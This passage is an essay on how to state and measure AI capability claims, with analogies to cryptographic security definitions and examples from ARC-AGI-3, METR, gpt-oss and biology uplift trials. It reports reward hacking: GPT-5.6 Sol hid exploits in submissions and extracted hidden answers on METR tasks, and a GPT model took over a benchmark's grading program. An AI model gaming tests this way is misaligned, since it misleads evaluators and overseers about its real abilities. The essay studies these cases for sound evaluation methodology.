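Internet access also creates a trivial way to win, much like decrypting the forbidden ciphertext. Many of the hacking puzzles came from public competitions with published solutions. Wallace and colleagues therefore blocked the sites that carried these solutions and any page that contained the answer. A claim about "a model with internet access" should mention such exclusions, because a real attacker can visit the blocked sites, although a new target won't have a published solution.

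Retries help if the elicitor can tell which attempt succeeded, as in a hacking puzzle, where a solver who breaks in finds a secret string. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker can make that many attempts in private when searching published source code for flaws, but would probably be detected making them on somebody else's live network. Without feedback, the elicitor can only do something like take the most common of several answers, which didn't raise the score on a set of multiple-choice biology questions.

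Hints are another kind of access to the task. Wallace and colleagues had models attempt a whole attack in simulated networks, and every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduces a benchmark of puzzle games in which a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. Humans can solve every game. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed, so it isn't a success probability, but it depends on access in the same way.

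On 3 September 2026, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. The weights and the games were the same. The difference lay in what the model could remember from one move to the next:

- The Standard harness works identically for every company's models. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write down.
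- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own developer designed. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. Four of them are shown here, with the cost of each run:

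| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, so predicting from the budget alone would have given the wrong order.

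OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had access to its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. With both settings changed, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gains from a higher score, but ARC Prize itself ran the later tests on Astra and saw a larger difference in percentage points.

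In the template, which score counts as Astra's capability depends on whether the harness belongs to the elicitor or to the rules. If O is OpenAI's programming interface, where customers can switch such memory features on, then both harnesses are elicitors within O. The 99.9% is then the better lower bound on Cap, and the 62.7% only shows that a weaker elicitor did worse. If O allows only visible notes to pass from one move to the next, the adapter breaks the rules and 62.7% is the best known result. The adapter score is more relevant to a company that wants to use Astra, because the company will presumably use the memory features too.

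ARC Prize keeps the restriction because it wants to compare models under identical conditions and believes that an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games this way. Letting people build any harness they like could also inflate scores. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Most of the skill behind the 97.1% seems to have come from the people who built the harness. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, which supplies memory but no knowledge of any particular game.

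However, identical conditions can still favour one model over another. OpenAI trains its models to rely on retained reasoning, so a harness that discards it may lower their scores more than those of competing models trained differently. The Standard score clearly measures how models perform under one interface, but not how close each came to its own best performance.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could write and run code. Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then programs for combat and for tracking moving guards. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the human players had no such tools.

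It now labels its scores by harness, but news reports often dropped the labels. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but part of the published gap came from the change of harness.

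### A claim about weights that anyone can download

A company that serves a model from its own computers can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this to copies people have already downloaded. Wallace and colleagues criticize earlier open-weight releases for reporting mainly how often the model refused dangerous requests, because an attacker can train the refusals away. From the day of release, a claim about published weights therefore has to hold for elicitors who train the model further.

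OpenAI made such a claim about gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker who has technical expertise and good training infrastructure, can collect specialized data, and can spend $1 million to $10 million on computation, but can't afford to build a comparable model from scratch. In RAND's classes, this budget ranges from that of a criminal syndicate to roughly that of an ordinary operation by a leading state agency, far below the billion dollars of a top-priority operation.

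OpenAI acted as the attacker and trained versions of the model for biology and for hacking. In biology, training raised many scores, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one, where it led by a single point. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3. In hacking, the training made little difference, and o3 matched or beat every version.

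OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI then published the weights.

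The full claim is that nobody with the weights and a few million dollars can bring gpt-oss to High. The evidence is that one strong team tried and failed. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited, their scaffolds were simple, and most of the tests are harmless stand-ins for the real tasks. A better elicitor may exist, and an attacker has as long as they like to look for it. If one turns up in 2030, OpenAI can't respond by changing O. A release decision therefore needs a margin for methods that haven't been invented yet, and the study doesn't quantify that margin.

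### When evaluators have less access than attackers

An outside evaluator may get API access to a model for a few weeks before its release. Someone who steals the model's weights, or downloads them if they are published, can work on it for years. One might object that outside evaluations are worth little, since the evaluator is a weaker elicitor than the one people fear.

Limited access seriously weakens "cannot" claims but not "can" claims, because an evaluator's successes carry over to people with wider access and the failures don't. When most of the failures are refusals, the evaluator has tested the safeguards and should report that. When government testers work with the safeguards switched off, their successes don't show that an ordinary customer could do the same.

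Permission to query a model also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator knows how to use it well. The low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol came from competent testers who could have changed both settings. OpenAI says it had seen the same problem on another public benchmark, where a generic harness also dropped the model's reasoning. OpenAI had a commercial reason to find out why its model scored badly on puzzles, but a company has much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. Evaluators should therefore ask for the recommended settings in advance and publish the ones they used.

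Some claims need no inside access. ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that Astra carries from move to move, but it can count the moves and see whether Astra completes the game. This is enough to support a claim about the result, even if ARC Prize can't fully explain how the model reached it.

For anything stronger, the company has to give the evaluator the same access it has or run the evaluator's tests itself. The SecureBio tests of gpt-oss, a joint effort of this kind, provided an outside check on the model's answers, but the result still depended on how well OpenAI had simulated the attacker. OpenAI did not publish the versions it had trained for the study, so an outsider would need the seven-figure budget as well as the weights to repeat the whole experiment. Refuting OpenAI's claim could cost far less, because it takes only one successful elicitor, and anyone has been free to look for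 one since the release.

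## What counts as success, and how often it must happen

A single successful elicitor can refute a "cannot" claim only if everyone agrees that it succeeded. Two testers with the same model, tasks, access and budget can still reach different conclusions if they disagree about what counts as success, or about how often a model must succeed before it "can" do the task.

### Trivial wins

The chosen-ciphertext game forbids the adversary from requesting decryption of the challenge ciphertext, since that would win against any cipher. Cryptographers call this a trivial win, and deciding which wins are trivial is surprisingly hard. Rogaway and Zhang (2018) point out in *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions* that chosen-ciphertext security for public-key encryption has four variants. Two are equivalent, every other pair differs, and researchers have not always made clear which variant they meant.

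Rogaway and Zhang derive the rule from the scheme's correctness condition, which requires that decrypting an encrypted message returns that message. In their game, the adversary submits a message m and receives a ciphertext c, which encrypts either m or a string of zeros of the same length. Asking for the decryption of c would reveal which one. But every correct scheme has to return m when c encrypts m, so this attack works against secure and insecure schemes alike. The game therefore stops answering once correctness alone determines the answer to the adversary's question. By this standard, two of the four variants are wrong because they also cancel wins that correctness doesn't make inevitable.

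Instead of staying silent when the adversary asks a forbidden question, the game could answer it and declare the adversary the loser at the end. Rogaway and Zhang prove that the two rules give equivalent definitions if an efficient program can recognize the forbidden questions, because the adversary can then run this program itself and avoid them.

For a capability claim, a similar test is whether the same move would have worked regardless of the task. An agent that finds the answer key in an unprotected folder would succeed just as easily if the task were ten times harder. The rule shouldn't exclude much more than this. If a tester rejects every solution that the task designer didn't expect, a model that finds a legitimate shortcut will look less capable than it is. What counts as success also depends on the purpose of the claim. The GPT model that took over the program running *CryptanalysisBench*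 showed no skill at cryptanalysis, but the same exploit might well count as a success in a claim about hacking.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures models by their time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

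1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they need. For some tasks it relies on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times in a scaffold, up to a limit on tokens and time.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

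A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. The model itself usually finishes them several times faster than a human.

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The 50% horizon depends on how one scores such attempts:

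| Cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data at all for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that this changed none of its conclusions.)

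METR counts a cheating attempt as a failure, just as cryptography makes an adversary forfeit if it asks a forbidden question. The rule doesn't reduce a cryptographic adversary's measured success, because the definition takes the best adversary, and the best one avoids forbidden questions. METR tested only one elicitor, and the model did cheat. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, so the 11.3 hours may underestimate the best elicitor's result, especially since METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. The figure could also be too high, because any cheating that METR's automatic filters and human reviewers missed still counts as success.

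Scoring cheats as failures makes sense for a customer who wants working software from this setup, since they can't use a program that passes the tests without working. The figure of over 270 hours reflects the ability to get an answer accepted by any means, which might interest someone worried about hacking. But the tasks were not designed to measure that, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks.

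### When no program can check the answer

A program can check whether an exploit works or a proof is valid, but not whether legal or medical advice was useful. METR chooses tasks that it can score automatically and acknowledges that most jobs can't be scored this way. When it graded agents' work as a whole instead of by algorithm, they scored substantially lower.

A tester can still write down a winning condition for advice, for example that two out of three specialists, who don't know where the advice came from, would let a client act on it. The judges will make mistakes, and these matter most when success is rare. Suppose M gives good advice in 2% of cases, and the judges reject 10% of good advice and accept 5% of bad advice. They accept

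0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%

of all the advice, and nearly three quarters of what they accept is bad. If M gave good advice in 60% of cases, the same judges would accept 56%, and only about one acceptance in 28 would be a mistake. A panel like this can support the claim that M usually gives good advice, but it can't distinguish a model that rarely does from one that never does. There is also a danger that the best elicitor under this rule is one that makes bad advice persuasive.

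Alternatively, the tester can let people follow the advice and check whether they reach their goal, such as getting a broken server running. This makes the check mechanical again, but it is slow. The result also depends on people's skill, so the tester needs to compare them with similar people who work without the model.

### How often is often enough

In *Security levels in cryptography*, Galbraith compares two algorithms that each succeed once in 2^10 attempts, or about one in a thousand. That success rate makes an algorithm useless in a mathematics package, but it is high enough for an attack to break a cipher.

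He quotes a textbook's view that it is prudent to limit an attacker who runs for 2^80 steps to a success probability of 2^-48. He thinks nobody is really worried about attackers who perform 2^128 operations. At the time of his lecture, all the world's Bitcoin mining machines would have needed 338 years to compute 2^100 hashes. He sees 128-bit keys as protection against attackers who do far less work and hope to be lucky.

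AI evaluators usually work with much higher probabilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model, a record at the time. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. Whether Opus 4.5 was a big step forward therefore depended on which threshold one looked at. (Both figures come from METR's original suite of 170 tasks. METR (2026) later expanded it to 228 and changed some of the old tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.)

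METR fits the curve for Opus 4.5 to the logarithm of task length, and going from 50% to 80% success shortens the tasks by a factor of about 11. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about 7 seconds. That number is too rough to take literally, but it shows why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. If one task in fifty is impossible because of a bug, even a model that solves every other task scores only 98%.

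The right threshold depends on what happens after a failure:

- **50%** works for comparing models, and for a programmer who can test the result in a minute and do the job by hand if it is wrong.
- **80%** may be enough for work that somebody reviews anyway. It isn't enough for a chain of unreviewed steps, because ten steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 11% of the time.
- **99% or more** is necessary for such chains. Ten steps at 99% all succeed 90% of the time.
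- **1% or less** can matter when attackers get many attempts. If 10,000 people each try once to misuse a model and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, about ten of them will succeed.

### What a success costs

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, an article from a company that tests AI models on hacking tasks, argues that a low success rate can give false comfort when attempts are cheap. It recommends also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. It gives two examples from tests of a leading model:

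| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Move through a network using a publicly known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The model succeeds more than twice as often at the network challenge as at the other, but each success costs over four times as much. Ranking the two challenges by success rate would therefore give the wrong order for cost per success.

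An attacker with exactly $224 may still fail, since that sum pays for only about 59 runs. With p = 1.7%, the earlier formula for k repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives:

| Runs | Chance of at least one success | Cost if the attacker uses all the runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | $3.81 |
| 59 | 64% | $225 |
| 100 | 82% | $381 |
| 175 | 95% | $667 |

To be 95% confident of success, the attacker should therefore budget about three times the expected cost, though they will usually succeed before spending it all. RAND's amateur has $1,000, which is enough for all 175 runs. On the network challenge, the same $1,000 would pay for 24 runs and give a 64% chance of success.

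Irregular concludes that if the cost is manageable, we should treat the challenge as practically solved. That seems right for an attacker who can repeat these particular runs, but the cost estimates may be rough. Evaluators typically make a few dozen or a hundred runs, so a low success rate may come from very few successes. If the 4.16% came from one success in 24 runs, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 0.1% to 21%. At $40.18 a run, the cost per success could then be from about $190 to $38,000.

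### Bits of security

Cryptographers use the same ratio to measure how hard a scheme is to break. If an attack takes T units of work and succeeds with probability ε, the scheme has at most log2(T/ε) bits of security. Its security level is the smallest such value over all attacks. For key search on AES-128, T/ε is 2^128 however many keys the attacker tries, because the chance of success is proportional to the number of keys tried.

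Irregular's expected cost per success is T/ε, with T measured in dollars. Taking the base-2 logarithm, $224 is 7.8 bits and $965 is 9.9 bits. Each figure describes one elicitor, so the best elicitor may pay less.

Galbraith points out that an attacker's chance of success doesn't always grow in proportion to the work done. The standard attack on elliptic curves succeeds when a value repeats, as in the birthday paradox, so a tenth of the work gives only about a hundredth of the chance. He calculates that a 206-bit curve is enough to limit an attacker with 2^80 steps to a success probability of 2^-48. Engineers normally use 256 bits for this security level, and he calls his own opinion controversial.

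Stopping early can be even worse for an AI agent. On AISI's simulated company network, no model finished with less than 30 million tokens, so a hundred attempts with a million tokens each would probably all have failed. But in Irregular's network challenge, stopping runs early would have lowered the cost per success. Successful runs cost $7.15 on average, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit. At least half of the successful runs must have cost less than twice that average, or $14.30. An attacker who stopped every run at $14.30 would keep at least half of the successes and pay at most about $690 per success, instead of $965.

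The ratio T/ε also needs a correction for yes-or-no questions, where guessing already succeeds half the time. *On the Bit Security of Cryptographic Primitives* (Micciancio and Walter, 2018) distinguishes search problems, such as finding a key, from decision problems, such as telling which of two cases holds. It divides the cost by the success probability for a search problem, and by the square of the advantage for a decision problem if the adversary always answers.

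Watanabe and Yasunaga, in *Bit Security as Computational Cost for Winning Games with High Probability*, explain the difference by asking how much computation it would take to win with a probability of, say, 99%. Their outer adversary runs an ordinary adversary many times. In a search game, each run receives a fresh challenge, and one correct answer is enough. In a decision game, the secret bit stays the same, and the outer adversary has to infer it from many unreliable guesses.

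If a model produces a working exploit in 1% of independent runs, 459 runs give a 99% chance of getting at least one. If the model instead only answers whether a program is flawed, and is correct in 50.5% of independent runs, its advantage over guessing is also 1% (2 × 50.5% − 100%). But a majority vote then needs about 54,000 runs to be correct with 99% probability. A claim that a model "finds flaws" should therefore specify whether the model has to produce an exploit or only say whether a flaw exists.

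Micciancio and Walter also let the adversary answer "don't know", which can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the model recognizes the correct answer in 1% of runs and guesses in the others, so it is correct 50.5% of the time. If it answers "don't know" instead of guessing, every other answer it gives is correct, and 459 runs are again enough.

Cryptographers haven't settled on one definition of bit security. Lee, in *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage*, proposes a third and gives examples meant to show that both earlier ones are ill-defined. For a capability claim, it is safer to report the cost per run and the success rate separately, so readers can combine them to suit their question.

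### When more attempts don't help

All these calculations assume that the elicitor recognizes a success, that failures have few consequences beyond the expense of the run, and that attempts are independent.

If the elicitor can't recognize a success, then after 100 runs of Irregular's cheaper challenge, one or two of the answers would probably be correct, but picking one at random would still succeed only 1.7% of the time. Paying an expert $50 to check each answer would solve this, but it would raise the cost per success from $224 to ($3.81 + $50)/0.017, or about $3,170. For tasks such as designing a new material, where checking an answer may take weeks in a laboratory, the checks could easily cost more than running the model.

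Failures can also have consequences. Irregular has in mind attackers who target many systems and don't care which one they break into. It contrasts them with an attacker who wants to get into one particular live system, where a failed attempt can alert the defenders or close the path for good. Suppose each failed attempt carries a probability d of detection, which ends the whole operation. An attacker with unlimited money then succeeds with probability

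p / (p + (1 − p) × d),

where p is the success rate per attempt. With p = 1.7% and d = 5%, this is 26%, and with d = 20% it is only 8%. An attacker who succeeds 90% of the time would still reach 98% at d = 20%. Against a closely watched target, reliability therefore matters far more than cheap runs.

Independence is the hardest condition to check. Galbraith distinguishes two reasons why an algorithm may succeed only some of the time, which are that it makes unlucky choices or that it works only on easy instances. Repetition helps only with the first. For some cryptographic problems, including the one behind elliptic curve cryptography, anyone can convert a given instance into a random new one whose solution gives the solution to the original. An attack that works on 1% of instances then works on all of them after enough conversions. Nobody has a comparable method for programming tasks.

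METR's data show both effects. METR reports that GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose that the three groups are equally large, that the model has a 50% chance in each attempt at a task in the mixed group, and that its failures in the second group are permanent. Its average success rate is then 50%. The table compares the share of tasks it solves with what one would expect if every task had a 50% chance:

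| Attempts per task | Expected if every task had a 50% chance | Actual share solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58.3% |
| 5 | 97% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 66.7% |

If a run costs $10, someone who draws a new task for every attempt pays $20 per success on average, as the simple calculation predicts. This applies to Watanabe and Yasunaga's search games and to Irregular's attackers with many targets. Someone who needs a solution to one particular task has a one-in-three chance of never getting it, however much they spend. After five failures on that task, the probability that the model can't solve it has risen from 33% to 97%, so they should probably change the method or hire a human.

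Assuming that a model will always fail a task it has not yet solved may be too pessimistic. METR makes six runs per task, and a model with a 10% chance of success on each run would fail all six about 53% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report how much they spent on unsolved tasks before stopping. As Irregular notes, a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 in tokens is very different from one abandoned after $2. Evaluators should also publish the number of successes for each task, because an average of 50% could mean that the model solves every task half the time, or that it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

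## Advantage over a baseline, and uplift

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as success, a success rate must be compared with the baseline, p0, to show how much the model contributed. Cryptographers similarly subtract the success probability an adversary could achieve by guessing.

### What guessing achieves

In the left-or-right game, the baseline is one half, the success probability of a coin toss. Other games have other baselines. If an adversary has to recover a whole message chosen at random from all strings of m bits, a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/2^m, which is one half for a single bit and practically zero for 128 bits. In *Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare and Rogaway prove that an adversary's chance of recovering such a message is at most 1/2^m plus the left-or-right advantage of a related adversary.

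Real messages are rarely that random. Suppose the investor who sends encrypted orders to a broker buys 90% of the time. Somebody who always guesses "buy" is right 90% of the time without looking at the ciphertext. The lecture slides *Defining security of cryptographic primitives* have students find the flaw in a definition that ignores this. It calls a cipher secure if adversaries who see the ciphertext have only a negligible chance of computing a given property of the message. No cipher could meet this definition, because the property could be whether the investor is buying.

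### Semantic security

Goldwasser and Micali's definition from 1982, semantic security, avoids the flaw by making a comparison. A scheme is secure if an adversary who sees the ciphertext can work out nothing about the message that it couldn't have worked out just as easily without the ciphertext. For a single message, Bellare and Rogaway's version runs as follows:

1. The adversary chooses a distribution of messages of equal length, such as "buy" 90% of the time and "sell" 10%.
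2. The game draws a message M from it. In the real experiment, the adversary receives an encryption of M. In the comparison, the game draws a second message M′ independently from the same distribution, and the adversary receives an encryption of M′ instead.
3. The adversary names a property of M and guesses its value.

The advantage is the probability of a correct guess in the real experiment minus the probability in the comparison. An adversary that guesses correctly 91% of the time with the real ciphertext and 90% of the time with an unrelated one has an advantage of 0.01.

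A program can run the comparison without the real ciphertext. It picks its own key, draws and encrypts its own M′, gives the result to the adversary and reports the adversary's guess. Cryptographers call this program a simulator. If the simulator guesses as well as the adversary does with the real ciphertext, the ciphertext did not help the adversary.

Left-or-right security guarantees semantic security. If an adversary gains from seeing the real ciphertext, a second adversary can draw M and M′ itself, submit them as a left-or-right pair and give the first adversary the resulting ciphertext. The second adversary answers "left" if the first guesses correctly about M, and "right" otherwise. It has the same advantage as the first and takes at most about twice as long.

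### The uplift question

Uplift is what a person achieves with the model that the same person wouldn't achieve without it. For a person E with a fixed budget,

Uplift(E) = Pr[E wins with M] − Pr[E wins without M].

The claim that M gives no uplift means that a substitute, such as a search engine, can serve as the simulator within the same budget. If someone can learn from M in an afternoon what would take a year to piece together online, M gives uplift to everyone who has less than a year.

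A simulator can restart the adversary repeatedly, but a person who has attempted a task will remember it. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to two groups and compare the groups' results. This gives the average advantage across the participants, whereas semantic security limits the advantage of every adversary within the budget.

High-quality answers don't imply uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon, people with little scientific training planned simulated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some used a model and others used only public tools, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model's instructions sometimes reached expert level in all four fields, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement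 over public tools only for radiological attacks.

One group in that study wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second, which comes close to comparing people with themselves. But no group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may be due to the extra day.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, participants worked on harmless stand-ins.

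The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers told them what to produce but not how, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models before a random draw divided them into two groups:

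- **Internet group (76 people):** search engines, videos, textbooks and read-only access to forums. The researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results.
- **Model group (77 people):** the same resources plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Success on the main measure meant completing three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each person was in. In the model group 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%), and in the internet group 5 of 76 (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, so the result gives no evidence that the models helped.

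The trial is also weak evidence that the models made no difference. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points for the uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but there were too few successes to give the trial much statistical power. If the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. In such cases, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit chosen in advance. This trial would fail the test with a limit of 5 percentage points.

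Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the model group took about six days less. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The team also pooled the data from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74, a moderate loss, to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the main result, but it depends on assumptions about how the tasks relate to one another, and the team chose the analysis only after seeing the results.

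The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often supplied wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### The trial in the template

| Part | In the trial |
|---|---|
| M | any model from three companies, including two released during the trial |
| D | one sequence of three laboratory tasks, attempted by novices from the Boston area |
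| W | all three tasks meet fixed criteria in a blind assessment |
| O | chat access without safety classifiers, the internet and an equipped laboratory, but no human help |
| B | up to 156 hours over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts in that time |
| p | 5.2% |
| p0 | 6.6% |
| Uplift | −1.4 points (95% interval about −10 to +7) |

The table departs from the template in two places. M should be one fixed version, but participants could switch between models, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available partway through. And p is the average over a group, while Cap is the success rate of the best elicitor. Some members of the model group hardly used the models at all, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. A more skilled user might have gained far more than the average. (Heavier use did not predict success in cell culture, though.)

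The result therefore doesn't cover trained biologists, expert prompters, people with specialized software built on top of a model, or teams. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), an earlier study, also kept participants apart because the researchers had lone attackers in mind, though they note that uplift to groups matters too.

The budget excludes attackers who have a year, or who study at home in the evenings, which the rules forbade. It also excludes the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. The result does not cover models released after August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

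### Difference or ratio

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with the model by the rate without it. A ratio of 5 means that people succeed five times as often. The two measures can rank the same results differently:

| Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 5 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

If 1,000 people attempt each task, the model adds about 4 successes in the first row and 200 in the second. The difference is therefore the better guide to expected harm, while the ratio shows more clearly that a task almost nobody could do has become easier.

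Ratios don't transfer well between baselines, although Vaccaro and colleagues see their comparability across tasks as an advantage. The upper end of the pooled interval, 2.62, would be possible for a task that 6.6% of people complete without a model. It is impossible for cell culture, where the internet group succeeded 55.3% of the time, because it would require a success rate of about 145%.

If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has created a new capability. But if none of the 76 people in a control group succeed, the true success rate without the model could still be almost 4%, and a single success in the group using the model would trigger the warning.

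They also recommend testing the model by itself. This shows whether the person and the model together achieve more than the model does alone, or whether the person merely passes on the model's answer.

### Why a person's baseline is harder than a coin's

A cryptographer knows that a fair coin is correct exactly half the time, but researchers have to estimate a person's baseline, and that estimate has sampling error. For the same precision, a trial with two equal groups needs about four times as many participants as one with a known baseline, if the two success rates are similar. The baseline is also hard to predict. Forecasters in a companion study to the trial by Hong and colleagues expected 12.0% of the internet group to succeed, nearly twice the actual figure.

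The baseline also depends on who takes part. In the internet group, people with better nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. Gupta and colleagues therefore set a minimum and maximum level of prior education for most of their fields. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. A trial with high-school dropouts or doctoral students would have a different baseline, and probably a different uplift.

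Measured uplift also depends on how long the trial lasts. Suppose everyone needs 30 days for a task without the model and 24 days with it. A 25-day trial will measure an uplift of 100 percentage points, and a 35-day trial will measure none.

Finally, the baseline depends on which other models people can use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, warns that members of a control group may use commercial AI tools after hours, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If the true uplift is 20 points and a quarter of the control group secretly uses the model, the trial will measure only about 15. In the novice trial, four people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions.

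Outside a trial, people can use models other than M. As free models improve, people achieve more without M, so the uplift from M shrinks even though M hasn't changed. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide whether the comparison group may use other existing models.

### The hybrid argument

Cryptographers have a method for relating one large comparison to several small ones. Suppose a distinguisher receives five strings, which are either all random or all from a pseudorandom generator. It outputs 1 in 40% of cases if they are random and in 50% if they are generated, so its advantage is 10 points. To see where this comes from, replace the random strings (R) with generated ones (G) one at a time. With invented numbers in between, the result might be:

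| Strings | Chance of outputting 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| R R R R R | 40% | |
| G R R R R | 43% | 3 points |
| G G R R R | 44% | 1 point |
| G G G R R | 44% | 0 points |
| G G G G R | 48% | 4 points |
| G G G G G | 50% | 2 points |

The mixtures between the first and last rows are called hybrids. The changes add up to 10 points because each intermediate percentage is added once and subtracted once. At least one change must therefore be 2 points or more.

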